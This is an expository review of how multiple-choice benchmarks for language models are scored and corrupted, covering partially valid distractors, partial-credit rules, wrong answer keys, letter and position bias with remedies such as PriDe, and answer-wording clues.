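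*LINGGYM* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses distractors of this kind to test models on 18 little-documented languages. The model has to restore a missing word, usually with the help of grammatical notes. One distractor is similar in form to the correct word but has a different grammatical function, like "walking" where the sentence needs "walked". Another is close to the correct word in meaning, and the third is a random word from the same chapter of the grammar book. A model that often chose the "walking" type and seldom the random word would probably have recognised the root but not the grammar.

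Exam writers have long used partially correct distractors. *SCDE* (Kong, Gangal and Hovy, 2020) contains 5,959 passages from school English exams, each with about five missing sentences and about seven candidates to fill them. In a passage about studying abroad, one gap follows a statement that the reader will be going as a student and not as a tourist. A distractor about following local trends to avoid standing out as a foreigner fits that statement well. The correct answer, about reading up on the country's history and culture, fits better only when read with the whole passage.

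Kong and colleagues measured how much the teachers' distractors mattered by testing a version of BERT-large that they had trained on such passages:

| Distractors | Gaps filled correctly | Passages with every gap correct |
|---|---|---|
| Written by teachers | 71.7% | 29.9% |
| Random sentences from other passages | 77.9% | 50.9% |
| None | 80.9% | 62.0% |

The first two rows have the same number of candidates, so the difference between them comes from the content of the distractors. But random sentences are usually off topic as well, so the experiment does not separate the effect of partial correctness from the effect of staying on topic.

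### Historical distractors and the effect of style

Partially correct answers are hard to avoid in Chronologic because an answer has to fit the period, the type of text and the writer's point of view as well as the facts. Underwood and colleagues wrote 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930, and took nearly all the correct answers from those texts. One question asks how central the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, as an Indian nationalist historian would have answered in 1922. The correct answer stresses that Indians had founded a college long before Macaulay intervened. One distractor, from an 1882 colonial government report, credits Macaulay. It is on the right topic and from the century the questions cover, but it has the wrong point of view.

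Each question has three to seven distractors, and the question writers marked the strongest ones in advance as "partially valid". Underwood and colleagues then used cloze scoring, dividing each log-likelihood by the number of tokens. On the 346 questions where right and wrong were hardest to separate, they measured how often each type of distractor beat the right answer:

| Type of distractor | Beat the right answer |
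|---|---|
| Marked as partially valid | 64% |
| Other text by a language model | 55% |
| Written by hand | 39% |
| From another historical source | 37% |
| From the same book | 28% |
| Other words of the same character | 23% |
| The right answer, negated | 17% |

They take the 64% as independent evidence that people can judge how strong a distractor is. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because language models wrote most of the partially valid distractors, and the models' other distractors already won 55% of the time. Much of the strength of the partially valid ones may therefore come from wording to which a modern model assigns a high probability. The result for negated answers supports this explanation. Negated answers change the meaning but keep most of the old-fashioned wording, so their style is nearly the same as the right answer's, and the right answer usually won.

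Style also explains why some models scored below chance. With one right answer and three to seven distractors, random guessing would be right between 12.5% and 25% of the time. These are some of the accuracies under cloze scoring:

| Model | Filling gaps | Writing to fit a context | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie 1930 (13B), trained on text from before 1931 | 39.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% |
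| Talkie web (13B), trained on web text | 18.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6% | 9.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B with further training on period text | 36.2% | 14.9% | 34.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8% | 8.8% | 38.0% |

A model can score well below chance only if something consistently draws it to wrong options. Here, the cause is probably the modern phrasing of many distractors. For example, an 1888 medical textbook explains blood flow with the sentence "The real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke", where a current model writes of a "primary driver". The answers to gap and writing questions are long enough for many such differences to add up. Further training on 119 old books more than quadrupled the smaller Qwen model's accuracy on gap questions, while its score on knowledge and inference fell slightly, as would be expected if the model had mainly become used to the older style.

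### Grading an answer against several references

Underwood and colleagues also had models write free answers. A second model could mark most of these as pass or fail, but for the 346 difficult questions they built a graded scale using the *Bradley–Terry model*, a statistical method for turning the results of paired contests into ratings, much as chess ratings do. Each answer has a strength θ, and the probability that answer i beats answer j is

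P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

The scoring has four steps:

1. A judge, Claude Sonnet 5, compares every pair of reference answers (right answers and distractors) in both orders and picks the one that fits the historical context better.
2. The Bradley–Terry model estimates a strength for each reference from these results.
3. The judge compares the new answer with every reference, which gives it a strength on the same scale.
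4. A formula converts the distance between that strength and the average strength of the right answers into a score from 0 to 1. An answer as strong as the average right answer gets 0.90.

One question asks what an American army engineer would have said in 1861 about whether rifled guns would replace large smooth-bore guns. It has two right answers, both from the engineer's text.

| Reference answer | Strength θ |
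|---|---|
| Right answer | 4.33 |
| Other right answer | 1.40 |
| Partially valid distractor by Claude Opus 5 | 1.34 |
| Distractor by Gemini 3.6 Flash | −1.61 |
| Passage from an 1873 text | −2.33 |
| Passage from an 1864 text | −3.12 |

GPT-4o answered that both kinds of gun would coexist "until rifled technology matures further". This answer beat the passages from 1864 and 1873 but lost to both model-written distractors, perhaps because it stated the outcome too confidently. Its strength was −1.65 and its score was 0.159, whereas pass-or-fail marking would have given it zero.

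The scale also shows that a partially valid distractor can come close to a right answer. The weaker right answer has a strength of 1.40 and the distractor 1.34, so the judge should prefer the right answer only about 51% of the time. The published figures imply scores of about 0.72 and 0.71, although the benchmark labels the right answer fully valid and the distractor half valid.

The scores are less precise than they look. Often every right answer beats every distractor, and then the size of the gap between them depends mainly on a statistical assumption. The value of 0.90 is also a choice, and Underwood and colleagues report that without it an average right answer would have scored between 0.33 and 0.65. To check the ranking, they asked six people to compare 90 pairs of answers. People agreed with the scale's ranking 68.9% of the time and with each other 66.7% of the time, so the scale did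 about as well as a human reader on a task that people find hard. When two models' average scores differed by ten points, a reader would prefer the higher-scoring model's answer about 55% of the time.

### Crediting partial knowledge

Graded comparison needs a judge and many references. A multiple-choice test can credit partial knowledge with less work by changing what the model reports and how the tester scores it. Suppose the options are Brazil, Argentina, Kenya and Norway, and a model that knows only the continents has narrowed them to Brazil and Argentina.

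One such rule is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and their ideal values, 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower is better. A model that gives Brazil and Argentina 0.5 each scores (0.5 − 1)² + (0.5 − 0)² = 0.50. A model that cannot distinguish the four options and gives each 0.25 scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75.

In elimination scoring, which dates to work by Coombs and colleagues in 1956, the test-taker crosses out the options it believes are wrong. With four options, each distractor crossed out earns a third of a point, and crossing out the key loses one point. The model that crosses out Kenya and Norway earns 0.67. If it also crossed out Argentina or Brazil at random, it would score either 1 or −0.33, an average of 0.33, so it does better to stop.

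*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tested these and other rules from education on language models. One was elimination scoring without the penalty, so crossing out the key reduces the item's score to zero but no lower. Another lets the model answer until it is correct, which with four options earns 1, 0.67, 0.33 or 0 for success on the first, second, third or fourth attempt. The table gives the expected score under each rule, with the best strategy for a model that knows nothing.

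| Rule | Knows the answer | Knows only continents | Knows nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Elimination with a penalty | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Elimination without a penalty | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Answering until correct | 1 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Some of these rules give guessing a higher score than ordinary accuracy does. Without the penalty, a model that crosses out two options at random keeps the key half the time and then scores 0.67, for an average of 0.33. When a model may answer until it is correct, guessing scores half the marks on average. Such scores need their own baselines because the usual correction for chance is designed for a single choice.

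A second objection is that some rules also measure *calibration*, how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the model split between Brazil and Argentina instead puts all its probability on one of them, its Brier score is 0 or 2, for an average of 1.00 instead of 0.50, even though it knows just as much and has only overstated its confidence. Confidence-based marking, which *Check The Scoreboard* also tested, measures calibration too. An answer at the highest confidence level earns 3 points if it is right and loses 6 if it is wrong, so this level gives the best expected score only when the model is more than 80% sure. This is useful to testers who care about reliable confidence, but a lower score could then mean either less knowledge or worse calibration.

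The Brier score also gives no special credit for preferring a partially correct distractor. A model that gives Brazil 0.5 and Argentina 0.5 scores 0.50, while one that gives Brazil 0.5 and splits the rest evenly among the three distractors gets a better score, 0.33. To reward choosing Argentina over Kenya, a tester would have to set Argentina's ideal value above zero, much as Chronologic's editors gave their partially valid distractors 0.5.

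*Check The Scoreboard* compared how different scoring rules rank 31 models. On ARC, just rephrasing the instructions for ordinary accuracy gave a ranking that correlated at 0.93 with the original. Confidence-based marking changed the ranking no more than rephrasing did (0.95), but reporting probabilities and answering until correct changed it more (both 0.86), and elimination changed it most (0.80). The paper concludes that these rules test different abilities. Some of the change may come from how models respond to unusual instructions, since Llama 3.1 70B crossed out fewer options than any other model on ARC and MMLU. The ARC rankings also change easily because the models' accuracies are close together.

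Letting models answer until correct produced the ranking closest to that of LLM Arena, where users vote for the reply they prefer. It also raised the median input per question on the hardest benchmark from about 1,600 tokens to about 45,700.

### Marks for several statements or answers

A third objection is that scores under different rules are hard to compare, because each rule credits partial knowledge differently. Vietnam's school-leaving exam has questions with four statements to mark as true or false. Getting 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 of them right earns 0, 0.10, 0.25, 0.50 or 1.00 points, so three correct judgments out of four earn only half the marks. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applied this rule to eight models and compared it with giving 0.25 points for each correct judgment.

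On the 2026 biology exam, Qwen3.5-27B judged 11 of 16 statements correctly. So did a fixed pattern of answers that took no account of the questions, but its correct judgments fell differently:

| | Correct statements in the four questions | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3, 2, 3, 3 | 0.50 + 0.25 + 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.75 |
| Fixed pattern | 2, 4, 1, 4 | 0.25 + 1.00 + 0.10 + 1.00 = 2.35 |

The official rule is meant to reward complete mastery of a question, but here it rewarded luck. It also gives someone who tosses a coin for every statement an average of 0.306 points, more than the 0.25 expected from guessing on an ordinary four-option question. On the 2025 history exam, switching from credit for each correct statement to the official rule lowered Qwen3.5-27B from the 90th to the 77th percentile of human candidates. A benchmark that copies an exam's questions but not its marking can therefore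 give a misleading comparison with people.

Select-all-that-apply questions, which have several right options, raise the same problem. Suppose A, B and C are right out of six options. These are the scores for three responses under four common measures:

| Options chosen | Exact match | Precision | Recall | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| A, B, D | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
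| All six | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Precision is the share of chosen options that are right, and recall is the share of right options that the model chose. The *Jaccard index* divides the number of right options chosen by the number of options that are right, chosen or both. It gives partial credit, but a model that chooses every option gets half marks in this example.

*SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,604 select-all-that-apply questions. OpenAI's o3 had the highest exact-match score, 41.8%, although 87.5% of the options it chose were right. GPT-4.1 scored slightly lower on exact match (40.5%) but higher on the Jaccard index, which gives partial credit (75.2% to o3's 73.9%), so their order depends on the measure. Llama 3.1 70B was right on 89.6% of the options it chose, but its exact-match score was only 17.9% because it chose about one option too few per question.

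Xu and colleagues suggest that models choose too few options because they are mostly trained and tested on questions with a single answer. When they told three models how many options were right, the average exact match rose from 33.0% to 54.0%. Uncertainty about when to stop choosing may explain much of that gain, but knowing the number also makes guessing easier.

### Wrong keys and second right answers

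All these rules assume that the key is right. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, checked that assumption by having 14 experts review 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They estimate that 6.49% of the benchmark's questions are faulty:

| Fault | Share of MMLU |
|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% |
| Several correct answers | 1.54% |
| Wrong key | 1.42% |
| No correct answer | 0.62% |
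| Unclear options | 0.44% |

The faults are concentrated in a few subjects. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions were faulty, 33 of them because the answer key was wrong. In a formal logic question, (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C was marked right and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C was marked wrong, although the two formulas mean the same thing.

A question with two correct options can penalise the more accurate model. Suppose a question asks which country does not have Spanish as an official language, and the options are Brazil (the key), Guyana, Peru and Colombia. A model that classifies every country correctly except Guyana will always choose Brazil. A model that classifies all four correctly has two right answers, and if it chooses evenly between them, it will be marked wrong half the time. If Peru were the key by mistake, the more accurate model would always be marked wrong, while random guessing would be marked right a quarter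 of the time.

Partial credit does not solve the problem of a distractor that is also correct. If the answer key lists only Brazil but Guyana is also correct, a model that gives each a probability of 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.50. A model that splits its probability evenly between Brazil and Argentina, which is wrong, gets the same score. The tester has to accept both correct answers, reword the question or remove it.

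Across MMLU as a whole, the effect is small but can matter when comparing strong models. If each question with several right answers has two and a perfect model chooses evenly between them, the model loses about 0.8 points on those questions and another 1.4 on questions whose answer key is wrong. In the worst subjects, the faults change how models rank. Gema and colleagues compared ten leading models on all 100 virology questions and on the 43 without faults. On the 43, Llama 3.1 405B rose from eighth place to joint first, and GPT-4 fell from joint third to last. But their scores on those questions, 93% and 86%, differ by just three answers, so the corrected ranking is not very reliable either.

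Models did about as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones in professional law and formal logic. Gema and colleagues suggest that this may be a sign of memorisation, since knowledge of the subject should not lead a model to choose a wrong answer that is marked correct. However, 11 of the 18 faulty law questions and 9 of the 13 faulty logic questions had several correct answers. The answer marked correct can be one of them, so a model could often choose it without having seen the question.

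As in distractor analysis, a key that strong test-takers choose less often than weak ones may be wrong. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used the answers of 114 models to search for such keys in about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. For each item, they fitted two curves relating a model's general ability to its chance of matching the key, one where the strongest models almost always match it and one where they almost never do. Of the 200 items where the second curve fitted better by the widest margin, 95% had wrong keys, according to reference labels from GPT-5.4. Those labels summarised the judgments of several strong models, so both the search and the check depended on strong models' judgments.

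An answer key is not proved wrong just because strong models disagree with it. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) reports that every model gave the same "wrong" answer to one question about Scrum, a method of managing software projects. The paper describes that answer as defensible because the official guidance contains conflicting rules.

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) used a panel of models to find suspicious labels in a test of word meanings and left the decisions to human experts. On the 211 items whose labels changed, GPT-5.5 gained 190 marks and lost 5. Part of that gain comes from how the items were chosen, because the experts reviewed items where models' answers had differed from the label. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected faults in the expert-level benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. Accuracy rose by 7 to 10 points on average,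 and by 30 to 40 points on items whose question or answer had been wrong. Reviews guided by models' disagreement will tend to miss wrong labels that match strong models' answers, and those errors continue to raise scores.

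## Preferences for answer positions and letters

Correcting a benchmark's keys and distractors does not make a model's choice depend only on what the options say. It can also depend on where an option stands in the list and which letter it carries. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, give an example from the science test ARC-Easy. The question asks which type of energy a radiator gives off. The options are heat (the key), light, solar and electrical. They gave it to the small model Phi-3-mini in four orders, each time moving every option one place down and the last one to the top. Under letter scoring, the model chose A in all four. It was right in the original order, where A was heat, and wrong in the other three:

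| Option at A | Place of heat | Probability of A | Probability of heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical | B | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Solar | C | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Light | D | 0.68 | 0.32 |

The model answered correctly in one of the four orders, which is chance accuracy, but its probabilities reflected some information about the correct answer, heat. In each of the three failures, it split nearly all the probability between heat and the option at A, and its preference for A outweighed its preference for heat.

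### Telling letter bias from position bias

A is both the first letter and the first place, so the radiator item cannot show which of them attracted the model. *Position bias* is a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list, and *letter bias* is a tendency to choose it because of its label. Three changes to the list help to tell them apart:

| Change | A model that favours the first place | A model that favours the letter A |
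|---|---|---|
| Reorder the options under fixed labels | Chooses the new first option | Chooses the new first option |
| Shuffle the labels over fixed options | Stays with the first option | Follows the letter A |
| Remove the labels | Still favours the first option | Loses its preference |

Reordering detects a bias without identifying it. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, used all three changes in the study that set the terms for later work. They tested 20 models on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA. First they moved every key to the same slot, a manoeuvre that can also help to separate habit from the content of the options. These are some of the accuracies on MMLU, without solved examples:

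| Model | Original keys | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| Falcon-40B Instruct | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.0% | 61.5% | 68.6% | 64.1% | 62.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

Llama-30B trailed GPT-3.5 Turbo by 14 points on the original questions but led it by three when the correct answer was always A. Models preferred different letters, even when they belonged to the same family and had the same training data, so the frequency of each letter in that data cannot fully explain the preference. Solved examples in the prompt could also change the preference: Llama-30B chose C too rarely with no examples and too often with five.

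To find the cause, Zheng and colleagues measured how evenly a model succeeds across letters. They calculated its accuracy separately for items with the key at A, at B and so on, and took the standard deviation of these figures. A model without a preference would score close to zero. The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU were:

| Version of the prompt | Standard deviation across letters | Accuracy |
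|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.5 | 67.2% |
| Labels 1 to 4 instead of A to D | 3.8 | 65.8% |
| Shuffled labels | 5.1 | 63.9% |
| No labels | 1.0 | 66.7% |
| Instruction to consider the options without bias | 6.1 | 66.3% |
| Instruction to think step by step | 4.5 | 66.8% |

Shuffling the labels hardly changed the imbalance in the model's answers. If the model had favoured certain positions in the list, shuffling would have spread that preference evenly over the letters. Removing the labels nearly eliminated the imbalance. Zheng and colleagues conclude that letter bias is the main cause and that position bias is a smaller, less regular one.

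The evidence from the other 19 models is harder to interpret. Removing the labels changed their scoring method as well as the prompt, because there was no longer a letter to score and the researchers compared the likelihoods of the options' texts instead. The results also varied by model. Llama-30B and Falcon-40B still had a pronounced bias without labels. For two Llama 2 models, the imbalance rose slightly on MMLU and ARC, perhaps because their letter and position biases had partly cancelled each other out.

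### PriDe, a correction for the preferred letter

Zheng and colleagues then developed a correction called PriDe, for "debiasing with prior estimation". It treats the probability of a letter as the product of two things, the model's general preference for that letter (the *prior*) and its belief in the option that the letter stands for:

P(letter i | order) = prior(i) × belief(option at i) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The method has five steps:

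1. The tester takes a small share of the items, such as 5%, and gives each to the model in n cyclic orders, where n is the number of options. Every option then appears under every letter exactly once.
2. In logarithms, the formula becomes log P(letter i | order) = log prior(i) + log belief(option at i) − log Z.
3. The tester averages this over the n orders, separately for each letter. Since each letter has stood for every option once, the average of the belief term is the same for all letters, and so is the average of log Z. What remains is log prior(i) plus a constant.
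4. Exponentiating the averages and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives the prior for that item. This doesn't require the answer key.
5. The tester averages the priors over the sampled items. For every other item, the model runs once, and the tester divides its letter probabilities by the average prior and takes the highest result as the choice.

An invented version of the radiator item with only two options shows the arithmetic:

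| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities with heat at A and light at B | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Probabilities with light at A and heat at B | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Estimated prior | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Second row divided by the prior | 0.80 | 1.60 |

The model chooses A in both answer orders. Its prior favours A by three to one, and after correcting for this prior, "heat" has the highest score in both orders.

With four options and a 5% sample, PriDe needs about 1.15 model runs per item (0.05 × 4 + 0.95). Averaging over the cyclic orders takes four runs per item, and averaging over all orders takes 24. A prior estimated in one subject area worked reasonably well in others, though accuracy could fall slightly when the areas were very different.

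The method applies the same average prior to every item, which is its main weakness. Suppose that for Phi-3-mini this prior were 1.5 times as high for A as for any other letter. Dividing by it would correct the two failures where A led heat by 0.56 to 0.44, because A would fall to 0.37 (0.56/1.5). It would not correct the third, where A would fall from 0.68 to 0.45 but still lead heat's 0.32. The model would be right in three orders instead of one, but its answer would still depend on the order.

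### How often answers change and where they land

Ok and colleagues separate these two effects. They ran 41 versions of open models on 12 benchmarks, with every item in all its cyclic orders. The *flip rate* is the share of items for which the chosen option changes at least once. The *positional skew* measures how unevenly the answers to those items fall on the letters, as the standard deviation of the letters' shares. A common bias score, the standard deviation of each letter's share of *all* answers, is exactly the product of the two:

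bias score = flip rate × positional skew

The reason is that an item whose answer never changes lands on each letter once as the options rotate. Only the items that flip can make the totals uneven. In this invented example, two quite different models get the same score:

| | Flip rate | Flipping items' answers on A, B, C, D | All answers on A, B, C, D | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 60% | 30%, 25%, 25%, 20% | 28%, 25%, 25%, 22% | 0.021 |
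| Model Y | 15% | 45%, 25%, 25%, 5% | 28%, 25%, 25%, 22% | 0.021 |

Model X changes its answer on most items but has little preference for any letter. Model Y rarely changes its answer, and when it does, it strongly favours A.

In the real data, the flip rate was strongly correlated with accuracy (−0.95), with more accurate models flipping less, while the skew was only weakly correlated with it (−0.33). The flip-rate correlation is partly arithmetic, because every item that flips produces at least one wrong answer. A model with 95% accuracy on four-option items can therefore flip on at most 20% of them. But the correlation was also strong among less accurate models, whose accuracy is too low for this limit to restrict their flip rate.

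Reordering the options probably changes a model's answer most often when the model is unsure. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka proposed this in a 2023 paper, arguing that a preference for certain positions decides the answer when a model is uncertain between its top choices. They found performance gaps of roughly 13% to 85% from reordering, according to Han (2026) in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*. Zheng and colleagues objected that the 2023 paper covered only GPT-4 and InstructGPT on a few tasks, and that it could not attribute the effect to position because it did not change the labels.

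That objection concerns the kind of bias, and later evidence supports the claim about uncertainty. Ok and colleagues compared the gap between the two most probable letters in the original order for items that flipped and items that did not. In a typical pairing of model and benchmark, a randomly chosen item that flipped had a smaller gap than a randomly chosen stable one 85% of the time. The figure was still 76% among items the model got wrong in every order, so the gap does not just reflect whether the model knows the answer. The radiator item fits this account, since A and heat were close in two of the three failures.

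### What the remedies cost and leave

The easiest remedy is to put the correct answer in each position equally often. Test writers cannot assume this will happen by itself, especially if a model writes the questions. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, had 10 language models and five image-and-text models write multiple-choice questions. Llama models often put the correct answer at A, Qwen and DeepSeek models often put it at B, and nearly all of them used D too rarely. A test with too many correct answers at A would raise the score of any model that tends to choose A. Asking for a balanced distribution helped, mainly with larger models and reasoning models, but testers can simply shuffle the options afterwards.

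Balanced keys make the average fair without making single answers reliable. The average of Llama-30B's four accuracies in the table above is 53.4%, almost the same as on the original items, and it conceals a range of 27 points. More thorough remedies require more runs:

| Remedy | Runs per four-option item | Mark for the radiator item | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced keys | 1 | 1 in one order, 0 in three | Answers that depend on the order |
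| PriDe with a 5% sample | About 1.15 | Depends on the order and the prior | Most of the flips |
| Averaging probabilities over the cyclic orders | 4 | 1 | Consistently wrong answers |
| Requiring a correct answer in every cyclic order | 4 | 0 | No credit for a slight preference for the key |

Averaging gives the radiator item full marks because heat totals 1.20 across the three failed orders, while no other option totals more than about 0.68, and heat also led in the original order. The strictest rule gives the item no marks. Both results are defensible, because the model favours heat once the effect of the letter is removed, but a user who saw its answer in only one order would usually have got a wrong answer.

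The strict rule almost eliminates luck. A model that guesses independently gets all four orders right on an average of one item in 256, and a model that always answers A never does. The score still depends on how many orders the tester tries. On the models that Ok and colleagues ran in all 24 orders, the four cyclic orders revealed flips on 37.7% of items, and all 24 revealed flips on 47.2%. They also describe a version by Gupta and colleagues (2025) that needs only two orders, counting an item as correct if the model is right in both the original order and one shuffled order.

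Another compromise takes two runs. The tester gives the item in its normal order and in reverse, then multiplies each option's two probabilities. Reversing a list of four exchanges A with D and B with C, so a preference that declines steadily from A to D cancels out. A preference for the outer letters over the inner ones does not. Ok and colleagues compared this method with PriDe on items with at least three options:

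| | No correction | PriDe | Normal and reversed order | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items that stopped flipping | – | 3.5% | 15.9% | 16.7% |
| Items that started flipping | – | 2.7% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Range of accuracy as the key moves | 16.7 points | 9.6 points | 8.2 points | 5.3 points |
| Pairs of models whose ranking depends on the order | 15.4% | 15.4% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| Change in accuracy | – | +0.5 points | +2.8 points | +2.9 points |

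PriDe lowered the skew by about a third but left the flip rate almost unchanged. Reversal removed about a third of the flips and lowered the skew by about a quarter. The two methods had nearly the same effect on the range of accuracy, but only reversal made the ranking of models more stable. PriDe is still a good option when running every item twice is too expensive.

Fewer flips do not always mean more right answers. When reversal stopped a model from flipping on an item, the model settled on a wrong option about two times in five. The share of items on which a model chose the same wrong option in every cyclic order rose by 6.2 points, more than twice the gain in accuracy. On about two in five of the flipping items where a model settled on a wrong option, it had already been wrong in every order, but had not chosen the same option each time.

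### Order effects in recent models

Much of this evidence comes from models that are now old or small, and the effect is weaker in strong reasoning models. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 five-option questions from the American law school admission test, once with the options in their original order and once with them shuffled. No model's accuracy changed significantly, and none chose the letters in significantly uneven proportions. The six larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, switched between right and wrong answers on 0.5% to 6.2% of questions. The two small models switched on 25% and 30%, with about as many gains as losses.

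Those changes need not come from the order, because a model can also answer the same prompt differently when asked again. In a separate test with the order unchanged, Ku's two small models gave the same answer five times in a row on only 35% and 45% of questions. Ok and colleagues controlled for this variation in three current OpenAI models. They used 535 MMLU questions, asked for a one-letter reply, and compared two calls with the same order to two calls with different orders:

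| Model | Answers that differed, same order | Answers that differed, different orders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

Reordering the options clearly added to the ordinary variation for only one model, GPT-6 Luna, by about four points. Its flip rate over all four orders was 34.2%, which would look like severe order sensitivity without the repeated calls for comparison. None of the three models showed a detectable preference for a letter.

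Some bias remains in harder settings. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tested models that watch a video and answer a multiple-choice question after seeing another model's attempts. On the five-option benchmark EgoSchema, the weakest model, Phi-3.5-Vision, chose A up to 8.0 points more often than A was correct, while the stronger models stayed within 1.4 points. Phi favored A when it replied with a bare letter, but showed no significant preference for A when it wrote "Answer:" before the letter.

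In 21 of 22 combinations of model and benchmark, models chose the last option less often than it was right. On the benchmark Video-Holmes, the shortfall was 7.5 points for Phi-3.5-Vision, 1.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.6 for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. The aversion is therefore smaller in the best models but still present, although the paper describes it as undiminished. The results cannot show whether models avoid the last place or the last letter, because all the study's benchmarks label the options alphabetically.

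### Tests of abstention and attitudes

Small order effects can matter more when a test has a pass mark. Han tested a version of Qwen3.8-27B with further safety training on KoBBQ, a Korean test of social bias. Many KoBBQ questions give too little information to answer, so the correct choice among the three options is "unknown". Across all three cyclic orders of the options, the model switched between abstaining and naming someone on 7.8% of 1,402 such questions. It abstained 92.6% of the time when "unknown" came first, 95.4% when it came second, and 95.2% when it came third.

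Most of these switches cancelled out in the average, and using a single fixed order misstated the abstention rate by only 0.21 points. But Han had set a pass mark of 93% in advance. Over ten random assignments of option orders to a larger set of 8,139 items, the rate ranged from 92.60% to 93.16%, so the model failed eight times and passed twice. The result varied mainly because the pass mark was so close to the model's average. A mark of 90% or 95% would have given the same result all ten times.

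Attitude tests have no correct options, so a tester can't balance the keys or compare accuracy between letters, but can still measure the flip rate and the skew, which don't require a key. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, note that in earlier opinion surveys, models' answers drifted towards random choice when the options were put in random order. In their own benchmark, a model advises a state in a crisis, and the five options in the escalation scenarios run from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. If the options always appeared in that order, a preference for the first position would look like restraint and a preference for the last would look like aggression.

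Jensen and colleagues therefore shuffled the options on every run and converted each chosen letter back to the option it stood for. Eight models answered each of 9,514 prompts five times. All five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and at least four matched on 67%. This disagreement reflects both the order of the options and ordinary variation between runs, because the models ran at a setting that lets replies to the same prompt differ. Separating the two would take repeated runs with the options in the same order, like those Ok and colleagues made.

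Shuffling also doesn't remove answers that depend only on the letter, but spreads them evenly over the options. Two of the five escalation options are a nuclear threat and nuclear use, so a model that always answered A would appear to choose a nuclear option 40% of the time. The actual rates ran from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, so the models' choices depended largely on the content of the options. But if a tenth of a model's answers followed the letter alone, they would contribute four percentage points to its nuclear rate, which is half of ERNIE's 8%.

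## Clues in the wording of the options

Shuffling the options stops a model from scoring higher by favouring one letter, but it doesn't remove clues in the wording, such as the correct option being the longest. Testers look for such clues with a *choices-only test*, in which the model picks an option without seeing the stem. If the wording contains no clues, accuracy should be no higher than chance, or than the score for always picking the letter that is most often correct.

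| Clue | Invented options (key last) | Why the key stands out |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | Heat; light; sound; heat, most of which the air carries away | The writer took more care over the true answer |
| Hedging | Always fatal; never harmful; cures all infections; may be harmful in large doses | True statements often need qualifying |
| Odd one out | Coal; oil; natural gas; solar | The other three share a property |
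| Plausibility | Whales are fish; bats are birds; spiders are insects; frogs are amphibians | Only one statement is true in itself |
| Grammatical fit | Pear; plum; fig; apple | The stem ends in "an" |

A choices-only test can detect the first four clues but not grammatical fit, which depends on the stem. Unlike the other clues, plausibility requires some knowledge of zoology to use, so it is debatable whether it is a flaw in the item.

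### The Story Cloze Test

*A Corpus and Evaluation Framework for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (2016) introduced the Story Cloze Test, in which a system reads the first four sentences of a story and chooses between two endings. The paper said that any model that did well would show "some level of deeper story understanding".

Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, challenged this with a classifier that judged story endings without seeing the stories. For each story, the same crowd worker had written a right and a wrong ending, so differences between writers could not give away the answer. In one story, John admits to a woman at work that he has been acting silly to make her like him. In the right ending she gives him a second chance, and in the wrong one he is happy about being rejected. Nine simple baselines had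 scored close to chance on the test. But people write differently when they have to make an ending wrong. Right endings were slightly longer (8.75 words against 8.47) and had more pronouns, while wrong ones had more negative words, such as "hates".

The classifier did not read the stories and used only an ending's length and short sequences of words and characters. It labelled 64.5% of endings correctly when judging them one at a time. When it could compare a story's two endings, it chose the right one 72.4% of the time, 2.3 points below the best published result. A language model that read the story and chose the more probable ending scored only 55%. Correcting for the endings' wording by subtraction raised its score to 67.7%.

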